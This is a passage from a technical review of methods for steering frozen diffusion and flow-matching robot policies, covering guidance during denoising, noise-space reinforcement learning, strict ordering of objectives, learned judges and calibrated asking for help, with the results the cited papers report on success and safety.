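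Du and colleagues say only that ordinary guidance gives incorrect samples. The description of the result as a sum comes from a toy example by Wang and colleagues, in which guided samples left the policy's distribution while samples from stochastic sampling fell in the distribution's nearest cluster. Stochastic sampling is also an approximation when the number of repeats is limited.

A better push would make the repeats unnecessary. In *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues derive one for a family of samplers that includes diffusion. It scores the finished plans that the half-formed plan might still become, rather than the half-formed plan itself. To compute it, one averages exp(−cost) over all those finished plans and takes the gradient of the average's logarithm. In the example, this push aims at 2 cm at every noise level. An exact calculation usually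 takes too much compute, so the researchers estimate the push from short simulated continuations or train a critic to predict it.

### Sketches in a maze

For the first test, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on four million steps of collision-free movement through a simulated maze. They chose 100 starting positions and drew a sketch for each. Some of the sketches crossed walls. The policy generated 32 plans per sketch.

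| Diffusion policy | Distance to sketch, best plan | Distance to sketch, average | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Guided diffusion brought the plans closer to the sketches but raised the collision rate from 1% without steering to 6%. Stochastic sampling brought them closer still and kept the collision rate at 1%. It took four steps at each noise level, so it needed about four times as much computation. It also used stronger guidance, with a setting of 60 instead of 20.

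Steering worked less well with another kind of policy, an action chunking transformer. Its 32 plans were all nearly the same, so ranking them left the distance at 0.26. Overwriting the start of the plan raised the collision rate from 16% to 35%, because the policy could not recover from the positions this put it in.

The policy in this test had trained with the same walls. Jiang and colleagues tried guidance against unfamiliar obstacles, placed across the usual route in three simulated manipulation tasks. A guided diffusion policy succeeded in 51% to 71% of trials. Their own policy, which uses a critic trained in advance to recognise the risk of collision, succeeded in 73% to 79%. Some of the remaining failures were collisions where the demonstrations had contained no suitable way round the obstacle. In others, the push away from the obstacle cancelled the upward movement needed to lift the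 object.

### Switching the guidance off halfway

In the second test, a simulated arm built a tower from four blocks. The policy had learned to pick up and place blocks in random order, and a person in virtual reality drew a path to the block that should come next.

| | Ranking | Guidance at every step | Guidance in the first half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (intended block) | 33% | 86% | 83% |
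| Valid execution (any block) | 100% | 15% | 84% |
| Both | 33% | 15% | 67% |

Ranking never caused a failed grasp or placement, but it could not send the arm to the intended block if none of the sampled plans went there. Constant guidance usually sent the arm to the right block but then disrupted the grasp or placement. It had the best alignment of the three methods but gave the person what they wanted least often.

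Switching the guidance off halfway through the 100 denoising steps lowered alignment by three points but raised valid execution from 15% to 84%. This works because denoising settles the outline of a plan before its details. In the early steps, noise hides everything except the broad direction, so the guidance only has to determine which block the arm approaches. The later steps set the exact line of approach and the position of the gripper. A hand-drawn path is useful for choosing the block but not for planning the last few millimetres. When guidance stopped halfway, the arm took a straight path to the same block, like those in its training data, instead of copying the curve of the drawing as it did with guidance throughout.

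The drawback is that the robot no longer follows the shape of the sketch. That doesn't matter if the person only wanted a different block, but if they drew a curve to keep the arm away from something, the unguided steps may straighten the curve.

### The same trade-off on a real robot

Wang and colleagues also built a toy kitchen in which a real arm put bowls into a microwave or a sink. They had 60 demonstrations of each task. The person watched the robot begin one action and then asked for a different one by clicking on the image or pushing the arm. An execution counted as valid if it succeeded and came in a possible order, so the microwave had to be open before the robot put a bowl into it.

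| | Unsteered | Guided diffusion | Stochastic sampling | Pushing the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 38% | 37% | 71% | 89% |
| Valid execution | 90% | 82% | 73% | 37% |
| Both | 34% | 32% | 55% | 30% |

Guided diffusion did not help here. The researchers had to keep the guidance weak, because stronger guidance made the motion incoherent without improving alignment. Stochastic sampling raised the share of runs that were both aligned and valid from 34% to 55%, but it also raised the share of invalid runs from 10% to 27%. In the maze, steering had not reduced validity, but that result did not carry over to a physical robot with few demonstrations.

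Pushing the arm produced the highest alignment and by far the most failures. A push puts the arm where the person wants it, but the policy then often has to grasp the bowl from a position the demonstrations didn't cover.

Wang and colleagues did not record contact forces or damage, so an invalid execution in these tests might be a missed grasp or something more serious. They list the slow sampling as a limitation and leave a user study to later work.

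### Guidance without a person

*VG-Steer* (2026) keeps the push during denoising but derives it from a stored demonstration that resembles the current scene. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) works with policies that produce actions one token at a time, so it instead inserts the user's tokens into the sequence and lets the policy complete the rest.

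*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which reads the instruction, identifies the relevant objects in the camera image and divides the task into stages. Other software locates points on those objects in three dimensions. For each stage, the model then writes a short program that scores a plan, for example by the distance between the gripper and a mug's handle. The program uses only operations that have gradients, so the system can calculate how to change a plan to raise its score.

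The sampler starts with a batch of plans and pushes them apart at first so that they cover different possibilities. At each noise level, it moves the plans towards higher scores, then copies the high-scoring ones and drops the low-scoring ones. Once the robot is making progress, the sampler steers less strongly towards higher scores, which gives the frozen policy more influence over the fine movements. Two thresholds on the score determine when the robot goes on to the next stage and when it retries the current one.

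Liu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with moved objects and altered instructions. The average success rate of a version of π0.5 rose from 23.7% to 36.8%. In CALVIN, another simulated environment, a diffusion policy with the new guidance succeeded in 94% of tasks with movable cubes and 87% of tasks with drawers, doors, buttons and switches. These are 7.4 and 9.6 times the rates without steering. Success fell almost to zero when they removed the push.

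The VLS paper reports that VLS also beat the method of Wang and colleagues in CALVIN. But the paper's version of that method chose from a fixed list of scoring formulas without human input, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model gives better guidance than a person would.

On a real robot arm, the frozen policy failed completely when the researchers replaced a banana with a mug it had not been trained on. With VLS, the policy scored 40% over 20 trials, on a scale that gives half credit for grasping the right object.

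The batches and repeated steps in VLS slow down every decision. VLS also loses the person's judgement. Someone who clicks on a bowl can see the glass beside it, but a scoring program that leaves out the glass won't steer the arm around it. Liu and colleagues measured task success but not collisions, so nobody knows how often such omissions cause them.

### Putting the objectives in strict order

A robot's objectives are usually combined in a weighted sum, which always lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. Suppose a delivery robot loses 30 points for going over a kerb that is too high for it and one point for each metre of lawn it crosses. It will cross 20 metres of lawn to avoid the kerb, but if avoiding the kerb means crossing 40 metres, it will choose the kerb and get stuck.

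A higher weight on the kerb solves this case, but a longer route can bring the problem back. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) instead ranks the objectives in strict order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. An improvement in a lower objective therefore cannot outweigh a loss in a higher one.

Let g be the cost of the higher objective (kerbs) and f the cost of the lower one (lawn). Steering on f alone would move the plan against the gradient ∇f. Jia and How move it against

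d = ∇f + λ∇g, with λ = max( (φ − ∇f·∇g) / ‖∇g‖², 0 ).

The number φ is the rate at which g has to fall. It is larger when the current cost is high, but never more than the local slope allows. If following ∇f already lowers g fast enough, λ is zero and ∇f alone determines the direction. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to make g fall at the rate φ.

For example, let the first coordinate point towards the kerb and the second along it, with ∇g = (2, 0), ∇f = (−1, 1) and φ = 1. Steering on the lawn cost alone would move the plan one unit towards the kerb and one unit backwards along it. Here λ is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, so d = (0.5, 1). The plan moves half a unit away from the kerb and still one unit backwards along it, because the correction changes only the part of the movement that conflicted with the higher objective.

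The policy proposes 16 paths at a time, and the system uses the same order to choose which one the robot takes. It first discards every path whose kerb cost is clearly higher than the lowest in the batch. It then discards the remaining paths with more lawn, and considers progress towards the goal last. Because the system only compares the paths with each other, one always survives. If all 16 lead to a high kerb, the robot still takes one of the least bad.

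Jia and How tested the method on 60 simulated deliveries, each with a usable route along the pavement, and repeated every test three times. The table gives averages.

| | Deliveries completed | Lawn per delivery | Failures at a high step | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Ordered selection only | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 9.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sums (three settings) | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 m |
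| Strict order, full method | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

The full method did better on both objectives at once by driving about a third further. Selection alone helped less because it could only choose among paths the frozen policy had already proposed.

The advantage of the strict order depends on how much the costs vary. Delivery routes differ greatly in length, so no single weight suits them all. In simulated manipulation tasks, where costs were similar across episodes, a well-chosen weight did as well as the strict order, but the strict order was easier to tune. In one task with six fixed obstacles, the strict order succeeded every time with settings from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so at only one of the weights tested.

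The "strict" priority only partly protects the higher objective. The formula guarantees that very small steps do not raise g, but larger steps still can. It also accounts only for the path immediately ahead. In three of the 180 steered runs, every step respected the order of priorities, but the robot entered an area with low costs and then could not get back over the kerb to the pavement.

The timing of the push is the reverse of what worked for block stacking. For navigation, Jia and How apply all the changes after the last denoising step, because the remaining steps would partly undo any changes made earlier. This suits a constraint, which should still hold in the final path, but it also means that the policy cannot repair the path after it is altered. To limit the damage, they cap how far each update can move the path.

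### Going beyond what the policy could do

All these methods start from motions the policy can produce. In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) regard this as a weakness, because a robot that has made a mistake may need a movement its policy would never propose. They train a separate, smaller model to turn a click, a drawn line or a rough direction into a draft of the motion. The system adds noise to the draft, and the frozen policy removes it. With no added noise the robot executes the draft exactly, and with full noise the draft has no influence. The system starts with little noise and adds more over the next few plans, which gradually returns control to the policy.

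On three real-robot policies, the motion followed the person's instruction in at least 97% of interventions. Average task progress also improved. For π0.5, it rose from 59.6% to between 72% and 90%, depending on the target. But at the moment of strongest correction, the action comes almost entirely from the new model, so very little of the frozen policy's behaviour is preserved. Zou and colleagues do not report collisions or contact forces, so their results do not show how this affects safety.

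A second policy can also supply the push. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, borrow classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that combines the outputs of two models at every denoising step. They freeze a pretrained robot policy, copy the part that generates actions and train the copy by reinforcement learning. The robot follows a mixture,

(1 − w) · (frozen policy's output) + w · (trained copy's output),

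with w between 0 and 1. They prove that this corresponds exactly to multiplying the two policies' distributions, each raised to a power, at any one noise level. For the finished action it is only approximately true, for the reason that Du and colleagues gave.

In simulated two-armed tasks, the mixture did better than fine-tuning the policy directly. With π0, a predecessor of π0.5, success at picking up a bottle the right way round rose from 82.8% to 98.4%. The gains with π0.5 were much smaller, at about three percentage points (two of the 64 test scenes) on each of three tasks. On the fourth, both methods succeeded every time. The frozen half of the mixture keeps its weights, but the robot never acts on that half alone. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the mixture kept the pretrained policy's abilities outside the new task.

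Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, use the same technique with a weight well above 1, and they set out to leave the original behaviour behind. The robot performs a task several dozen times, and a user picks the attempts they like best. Training then produces two versions of the policy, one from the preferred attempts and one from all successful attempts so far. The next policy exaggerates the difference between them. In idealised form, its probability for a trajectory is proportional to

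p · (p⁺/p)^w,

where p is the general version's probability, p⁺ is the preferred version's, and w is 5 in the experiments with π0.5.

Suppose 10% of all attempts lift an object above 12 cm, but 25% of the preferred ones do. Imitating the preferred attempts would raise the share of high lifts to 25%. With w = 5, it rises to 96%. The formula still gives zero probability to any trajectory that had zero before. But a neural network trained on higher lifts also produces some that are higher than any in its training data, and the next round starts from those.

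Over three rounds of 50 attempts each, a real robot arm learned to carry a cube at a height of 19.8 cm instead of 10.7 cm. In separate experiments, it learned to finish the task in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8 and to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds.

This was not always true. In simulation, pushing the behaviour further reduced task success by 20% to 30%, and in one lifting task success fell to roughly 30%. Before steering, the robot had performed that task in almost the same way every time. To test whether the two were linked, Rho and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5 on demonstrations with the same average carrying height, 15 cm, but different ranges. The version trained on heights from 12.5 to 17.5 cm reached about 24 cm with more than 85% success. The version trained on 14 to 16 cm reached only about 20 cm, and its success fell to about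 50%.

PrefPI trains 467 million parameters, 13.7% of the model, instead of keeping all the weights frozen. It also departs from the original policy on purpose. A robot arm that moves almost twice as fast or throws things could hurt someone in new ways. The researchers recorded task success and the quantity each preference targeted, and for the throws they laid a towel where the cube would land.

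## Steering a robot policy through its input noise

The guidance methods in the previous section adjust a diffusion policy's plan while the policy generates it. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), which leaves the generation process unchanged and chooses the noise it starts from. DSRL trains a small second policy, by trial and error, to pick noise that leads to success in the current scene. The large diffusion policy's weights never change.

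### Making the frozen policy part of the environment

The sampler normally draws each number in the starting noise w from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Some samplers also add fresh noise in every later round. DSRL requires a sampler that does not, so that in a given state s the same w always leads to the same action, a = π(s, w). Flow-matching policies such as π0 also have this property, because the network's output fully determines the path from noise to action.

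Like residual learning, DSRL treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, but the new policy outputs w instead of a correction to the action. The frozen policy π converts w into an action, which the robot executes. The reward for w is therefore r(s, π(s, w)), and the next state follows P(· | s, π(s, w)). A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from these rewards and states without access to the internals of π. It also avoids backpropagating through every denoising step, which is slow and numerically unstable.

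This requires only the ability to set w and read the resulting action. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore suggest that customers could adapt a proprietary policy over the internet, without access to its weights. They ran π0 on a remote server and trained the noise policy on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Fine-tuning π0 itself takes at least 22.5 GB with LoRA, or 70 GB if all the weights are trained. The method would not work with an online service that draws its own noise. In the real-robot tests with π0, the noise policy also received a 2,048-number summary from inside π0's vision-language network, so those tests used more than black-box access.

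### When many noises give the same action

If demonstrators nearly always grasped a cup the same way, the policy will turn most noise inputs into nearly the same grasp. An algorithm that learns the value of each noise input separately wastes attempts on inputs that produce nearly the same grasp. One version of DSRL avoids this by using two value functions, which are networks that estimate long-run reward.

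The action value Q_A(s, a) learns from what the robot did. Training minimises

(Q_A(s, a) − r − γQ_A(s′, a′))²,

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the steered policy would take there, and γ discounts later rewards. The noise value Q_W(s, w) learns from Q_A. The algorithm draws random noise, runs the frozen policy to find the resulting action, and minimises

(Q_W(s, w) − Q_A(s, π(s, w)))².

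The noise policy then learns to choose noise with a high Q_W.

Suppose the noise is a single number, and negative values make the robot grasp a cup by the handle while positive values make it grasp the rim. The robot tries 0.7 and drops the cup. An algorithm with a value function only for noise learns about 0.7 and perhaps nearby values. An algorithm that also has a value function for actions lowers the score of the rim grasp, and can then infer, without moving the robot, that 0.1 and 1.9 deserve low scores too. It can also learn from old recordings, which contain the actions but not the noise that produced them.

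On a simulated insertion task, the version with a single value function needed about twice as many samples. The tests on real robots still used that simpler version.

### Results on real robots

Wagenmaker and colleagues gave the robot a reward for completing the task and nothing otherwise. The cube policy had learned from 10 human demonstrations, and π0 is a general-purpose policy with 3.3 billion parameters.

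| Task | Frozen policy | Training episodes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | Small diffusion policy | about 40 | 2/10 | 9/10 |
| Switch on a toaster | π0 | 80 | 5/20 | 18/20 |
| Put a spoon on a plate | π0 | 65 | 15/20 | 19/20 |

The improvements with the cube and the toaster are too large to put down to chance. The spoon result is less certain, because chance would produce a gap this large in steering's favour about 9% of the time even if steering made no difference. On the cube task, a standard reinforcement learning method that started from the same 10 demonstrations failed all 10 trials, even when a person had stepped in to correct it during training.

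In simulation, DSRL raised π0's success at putting cream cheese in a tray from about 20% to nearly 100% within about 10,000 steps. Two other black-box methods barely improved π0 on this task or on passing a cube between two arms. One added a learned residual correction to π0's actions. The other sampled several actions and executed the one a learned value function ranked highest.

These weak results may be due as much to the size of the search as to the methods. In simulation, π0 outputs chunks of 50 steps with 32 numbers per step, or 1,600 numbers per chunk. DSRL's noise policy chose only 32 numbers and repeated them for all 50 steps, so it had far less to explore. Residual corrections did well elsewhere, for example in simulated tasks where Yuan and colleagues capped them and introduced them gradually.

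### Does every noise give a familiar action?

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a diffusion policy trained in the standard way outputs only actions like those in its training data, whatever noise it receives. If so, the noise policy could search freely without producing strange movements. But they also note that the diffusion policy matches the demonstrations only when the noise comes from the normal distribution, and that it may behave unreliably when the noise is unlikely under that distribution.

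The claim is too strong. Suppose demonstrators lifted a cup to 10 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the policy learned to turn noise w into a height of 10 + w. Ordinary noise gives heights between 8 and 12 cm about 95% of the time. If the noise policy picks w = 6, the hand rises to 16 cm, a height that the unsteered policy would reach or exceed about once in a billion attempts. The action is within the support, because every w has positive probability density, but it is far from the demonstrated heights. Such noise would hardly ever occur in a real network's training, so the network's output might not even be 16 cm.

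To prevent this, DSRL keeps every number in the noise between −b and b, with b usually from 1 to 3 when the robot learns by acting. The real-robot tests with π0 used 2.5. A single number falls beyond ±2.5 about once in 80 draws, but if all 32 numbers sit at the limit, the noise vector is 2.5 times its typical length, which practically never happens by chance.

How much the noise's length matters depends on the policy. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) multiplied ordinary noise by a constant and measured how often frozen policies still succeeded. Some of these policies were world-action models, which predict future camera images together with actions. Cosmos3-Edge, a world-action model, failed when the noise was more than 5% longer or shorter than usual. DreamZero-14B, another, kept working at 0.1 to 1.2 times the usual length but failed by 1.5 times.

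### Keeping the noise typical

Simsir and Oguz (2026) observed this problem in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* while training DSRL on a simulated running robot. Performance fell as DSRL chose larger and larger noise. They had set the limit b to 100, far looser than Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend, so the experiment shows what can go wrong without an effective limit, not how DSRL normally behaves.

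Their method, LP-DS, draws ordinary noise ε and adds a learned shift Δ, so that w = ε + Δ(s, ε). A trust region, which is a limit on how far a learned policy may move from a reference, keeps the average squared length of the shift below a chosen δ:

E‖Δ‖² ≤ δ.

Training maximises the estimated value of the noise minus α(‖Δ‖² − δ), where Δ is the shift. The penalty weight α rises when the average squared shift is above δ and falls when it is below, so the designer sets how large a shift is allowed rather than how strongly to penalise it.

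For small, smooth shifts, the KL divergence between the steered and the ordinary noise is approximately half the shift's average squared length. With δ = 0.35, the value used in most of the LP-DS experiments, this is 0.175 nats per decision. The frozen policy is a fixed function of the noise, so the divergence between the resulting action distributions cannot be larger than the divergence between the noise distributions. LP-DS therefore keeps the customised policy close to the original, in the sense defined in the introduction.

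Staying this close to the original policy also limits what LP-DS can do for safety. By Moroncelli and Roveda's lower bound, a policy within 0.175 nats of the original at some decision can be guaranteed to meet a new constraint there only if at least 84% of the original policy's proposals already meet it. For example, such a policy could not reliably keep the arm below a new shelf that half of the original movements would hit.

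The limit also applies to the average over states, not to each state. If the shift is zero in 99 states out of 100, its squared length in the remaining one can be 35, a move of almost six standard deviations. The trust region alone does not rule out such a large shift, though a separate cap on each number in the noise reduces the risk in the experiments.

LP-DS also keeps more of the original policy's variety than DSRL does. In a toy task with four equally good goals, the original policy reached all four, while DSRL always went to the same one. LP-DS still reached several goals with δ at 0.01 or 0.05, but only one at 0.1. After training in simulation, LP-DS raised a real robot arm's success at moving a cube from 18 to 33 out of 40 trials, and at hanging up a mug from 11 to 17 out of 20.

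Liu and colleagues fix the length of the noise more directly. In their method, low-rank noise steering (LoRN), a small network outputs a few numbers, usually 32, and a fixed random matrix spreads them over the whole noise vector. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction d. The method then mixes d with ordinary noise ε:

z = √(1 − s²) · ε + s√N · d,

where N is the number of entries and s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of steering. The squared weights add up to one, so the average squared length stays at N however strong the steering is. Adding a shift to full-strength noise, by contrast, tends to lengthen it.

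Because the network's output stays small, LoRN can steer noise with more than 500,000 entries. In the world-action models, the noise behind the predicted images affected the actions more than the noise behind the actions themselves. Steering the image noise raised average success across ten model-task combinations from 43.0% to 69.2%. DSRL, which steered the action noise, reached 50.1%.

### Typical choices that form an untypical sequence

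A steered policy can behave in a way the original policy almost never would, even if each of its choices is ordinary. Suppose a robot's hand moves half a centimetre at each step, left when the noise is negative and right when it is positive. Over 100 steps these movements mostly cancel, and the hand usually ends within 10 cm of the centre. LP-DS with δ = 0.35 could shift every noise value by −0.59. Each value would still look like an ordinary draw, but the chance of a left move would rise from 50% to 72%. After 100 steps, the hand would be 22 cm left of the centre on average. The unsteered policy would drift that far left in fewer than one run in 100,000.

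The trust region limits each decision separately, and the divergences add up over an episode. As with capped corrections, a real policy may pull the hand back, but the limit on the noise does not ensure this.

The same thing can happen within a single output. DSRL's shortcut for π0 repeats one row of noise for every step in the chunk. Each row may be typical, but 50 identical rows would never occur by chance. In tests by Liu and colleagues before any training, this shortcut lowered π0's success rate from 29% to 5% on the cream cheese task and from 71% to 22% on passing a cube between two arms. Repeated noise that LoRN had scaled to the correct length gave similar results, at 4% and 24%, whereas noise spread by a random matrix gave 28.6% and 69%. The repetition itself therefore appears to cause the drop, and noise of the correct length can still be atypical. DSRL can recover with training,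 but on a physical robot it would start out failing more often than the original policy.

### Skills the policy does not have

Choosing the noise can only select among behaviours the network can already produce. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few behaviours to choose from, and that their method provides no way to predict how much a given policy can improve.

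Suppose that in some state a share p of all typical noise improves the outcome by a given amount. Liu and colleagues show that a random selection of r directions, of the kind LoRN searches, misses all of this noise with probability at most (1 − p)^r. If p is 20% and r is 32, the probability is below 0.1%. If p is zero, no amount of training will help, because no typical noise produces that improvement.

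In practice, it is hard to tell whether a policy lacks a skill or just rarely uses it. GR00T N1.7, another general-purpose robot policy, failed all 10 physical attempts to put a cube in a bowl. With steering learned in simulation, it succeeded in 6 of 10. The unsteered policy evidently had the skill already, since it succeeded in 19.2% of simulated attempts. On a harder task, picking up a cube with one arm and handing it to the other, π0.5 failed all 120 simulated and all 10 physical attempts, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 50 scripted demonstrations. This raised physical success to 3 of 10, and steering the fine-tuned policy raised it to 8 of 10. The experiment does not show whether steering alone would have worked. With a reward only for success, it might have failed even if suitable noise existed.

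Gökmen and colleagues studied a different failure, in which π0.5 can make the right movement but reaches for the wrong object. In one scene, it should have picked up the butter but took something else with all 32 noises they tried. They add the learned offsets described in the introduction instead of changing the noise. They train 64 offsets so that each changes the policy's predictions consistently across scenes and differently from the others. Training requires recorded demonstrations but no labels or rewards. They then measure which way each offset moves the gripper. When a person or a vision-language model supplies a target, the system picks the best offset or calculates a mixture. With this steering, the robot picked up the butter in 26 of 32 attempts.

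Searching for better noise also worked, but slowly. On simulated tasks where π0.5 usually fails, 100 search steps per decision took 9.8 seconds and raised success from 4.6% to 15.6%. Mixing offsets reached 19.9% in half a second. The search is slow because a confident policy maps most noise to nearly the same action, so a typical small change in the noise changes π0.5's output by about a thousandth as much.

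Even with the exact location of the target, steering failed on about four-fifths of these tasks. Gökmen and colleagues point out that steering controls only where the gripper goes, while grasping and releasing still depend on the frozen policy, and that steering cannot create a motion the policy has not learned. Their proof that impossible actions stay impossible covers an idealised continuous sampler with offsets fixed in advance, but the sampler on the robots used a finite number of steps, and the best-performing version chose its offsets after drawing the noise.

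Even where the proof holds, unchanged support gives little protection. In a small two-dimensional test, the steered and unsteered action distributions did not overlap, though the original policy could in theory have produced every steered action. A robot can also hurt someone using only skills it already has, for example by reaching for a cup when a person's hand is in the way.

### The case for full fine-tuning

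If a policy lacks the necessary skill, the obvious alternative to steering is to change its weights. In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) argue that this need not take much more robot time than steering. Their method trains a value function on the robot's recorded experience. For each recorded state, the current policy then generates a group of candidate actions on the computer, and the value function scores them. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used earlier for policy customisation, raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to above-average candidates and lowers that of the rest. The robot does not move during this part, so the method can try many candidates without using more robot time.

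Patil and colleagues compared OGPO with DSRL and other methods in simulation. All the methods started from the same flow-matching policies, which succeeded at most half the time, and had no demonstrations to use during reinforcement learning. OGPO learned precise tasks and long sequences that DSRL struggled with. DSRL also did poorly on kitchen tasks where the original policy was weak, and in some tasks its performance collapsed despite heavy tuning. They explain that DSRL depends on the original policy already covering good actions, and that it cannot adjust the later denoising steps, where precision matters.

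They attribute part of DSRL's instability to their use of flow-matching rather than diffusion policies. Wagenmaker and colleagues, using diffusion policies, reported near-optimal results for DSRL on two of the same simulated tasks. OGPO was weaker on tasks with a dexterous robot hand, where a method based on residual corrections did well. The comparison supports fine-tuning when the original policy is poor or the task requires precision, but it doesn't show that steering is the worse choice for a policy that already works fairly well.

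OGPO gains this ability by no longer restricting the policy to actions within the support of the demonstrations, and Patil and colleagues report that it does go beyond them. It also exploits errors in its value function. In many of their tasks, the reward was −1 for every time step until completion, so the policy learned to finish faster, and its success rate then stalled or fluctuated. In a block-pushing task, it took larger steps than the demonstrators until the researchers added a penalty for large actions.

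Two remedies made training more stable. The policy kept imitating its own successful attempts, and it changed its behaviour only when several value functions agreed that an action was better or worse than average. These remedies guard against mistaken estimates of the reward, but not against harm that the reward leaves out. The policy would still imitate an attempt that succeeded by moving dangerously fast.

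### What the studies measured about safety

The five studies measure task success, reward, learning speed and variety of behaviour, and none reports violations of a safety constraint among its main results. Simsir and Oguz come closest with an obstacle-avoidance task, but they report success and reward without reporting collisions separately. They suggest that the trust region partly reduces the risk of unsafe behaviour, but say that deployment still requires safety checks and monitoring. The trust region, like KL divergence, does not distinguish a shift towards a person from one away from them.

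Gökmen and colleagues measured how rough the predicted movements were. When the system picked a single offset, the path was 5.8 times as rough as the original policy's, and 14 times as rough if they left out a training term that favours movements like those in the demonstrations. Success rates would not show this change, though rougher motion is not necessarily dangerous.

The reward in the real-robot tests of DSRL also did not account for side effects. A robot that knocked over a glass while putting the spoon on the plate would have received the same reward as one that moved carefully. The same training procedure could include a penalty for collisions, provided the robot could detect them.

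## Enforcing a new constraint: correcting an action or choosing another

Learning to steer a policy's noise takes practice episodes, but a robot has to avoid a new shelf as soon as someone mounts it. To do this quickly with a frozen policy, the system can either draw several proposed actions and choose one that satisfies the constraint, or change a single proposal until it does.

### Choosing with a learned judge

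The simplest way to choose is best-of-N. The policy draws N action sequences, a judge scores them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, trained such a judge and called the method value-guided policy steering (V-GPS). Their judge is a network that estimates the long-run value of an action, given a camera image and a written instruction. They trained it on about 175,000 recorded robot episodes, counting the last three steps of each recording as success. The method needs no access to the policy's weights.

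On a real robot arm, Octo, a small general-purpose robot policy, proposed 50 actions at every step, and the judge chose among them. Average success over six tasks, with 20 trials each, rose from 24% to 44%. Much of the improvement came from better timing. Octo alone tended to drop a mushroom before it reached the cloth, and the judge gave higher scores to actions that kept the gripper closed until the mushroom was in place. Success on that task rose from 35% to 70%.

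In simulation, the same judge raised the average success rate of five policies, but mostly by only a few percentage points. OpenVLA, for example, went from 24% to 27%. The researchers tried several settings for each policy and reported the best, so some of the smaller gains may be due to that choice. The judge also needed a competent policy to propose actions. In a task where it raised Octo's success rate from 49% to 84%, the success rate was zero when the proposals were random.

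*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) scores a policy's proposals without training a judge. A vision-language model uses the first camera image to draw the path the gripper should follow, and the system scores each proposal by how close its motion stays to that path. This improved success rates by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, and the benefit levelled off after eight proposals. Because the model draws the path only once, the scores don't account for a person who later reaches across the table.

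Selection works only if the proposals differ and at least one of them is good. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) notes that a diffusion policy trained on a single task can become almost deterministic, which leaves best-of-N selection with nearly identical actions to choose from. Its remedy was to stop training early, at the risk of a weaker policy.

In *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on real-world tasks unlike those in the judges' training data. The success rate was 12% with V-GPS, 19% with a method that predicts the outcome of each proposal, and 50% with their method. Their method favours the best of 32 proposals, adds noise to them, has the frozen policy remove the noise, and repeats this ten times. In simulation, simply selecting from the proposals instead of searching this way lowered average success from 65%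 to 54%. Each round of steering took 2.4 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that has to react to a moving person.

### Deciding when to act, ask or learn

A judge that always picks the highest-scoring proposal will pick one even when every proposal is bad or the instruction is unclear. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the judge other options.

The system samples ten action sequences and uses a world model, a network that predicts future camera images, to simulate each one. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome, then answers a multiple-choice question about which description matches the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option.

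The model's probabilities for the answers tend to be overconfident, so the researchers calibrate them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. They labelled the correct answers in 80 scenarios and noted the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct answer at any stage of each task. They then chose a threshold that admitted every correct answer in at least 69 of the 80, which is the number that a target of 85% requires. When the robot is running, every answer above the threshold goes into a set, and the set determines what happens next:

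- If it contains a single action sequence, the robot executes it.
- If it contains several answers, the robot asks the user a question.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and later learns a residual correction from what the person did.

For example, a user might ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The robot should then ask which hand that is, even if all ten proposals use the right-hand hole.

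The table shows what happened when a real arm received 20 ambiguous instructions about putting a cup in one of two bins.

| | Completed the task | Chose an action that failed | Rightly asked for help | Asked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated judge | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated judge with questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

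Calibration reduced the failing choices from eight to two. After the robot learned from human corrections, it completed more tasks but made four failing choices, because it no longer asked for help. The difference between two and four could easily be due to chance. Still, someone who looked only at the success rate would see steady improvement and miss a possible rise in wrong actions.

The 85% guarantee requires new scenarios to resemble the calibration scenarios, and the test instructions came from the same list. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct. If a description leaves out a glass in the robot's path, calibrating the answers cannot correct the omission.

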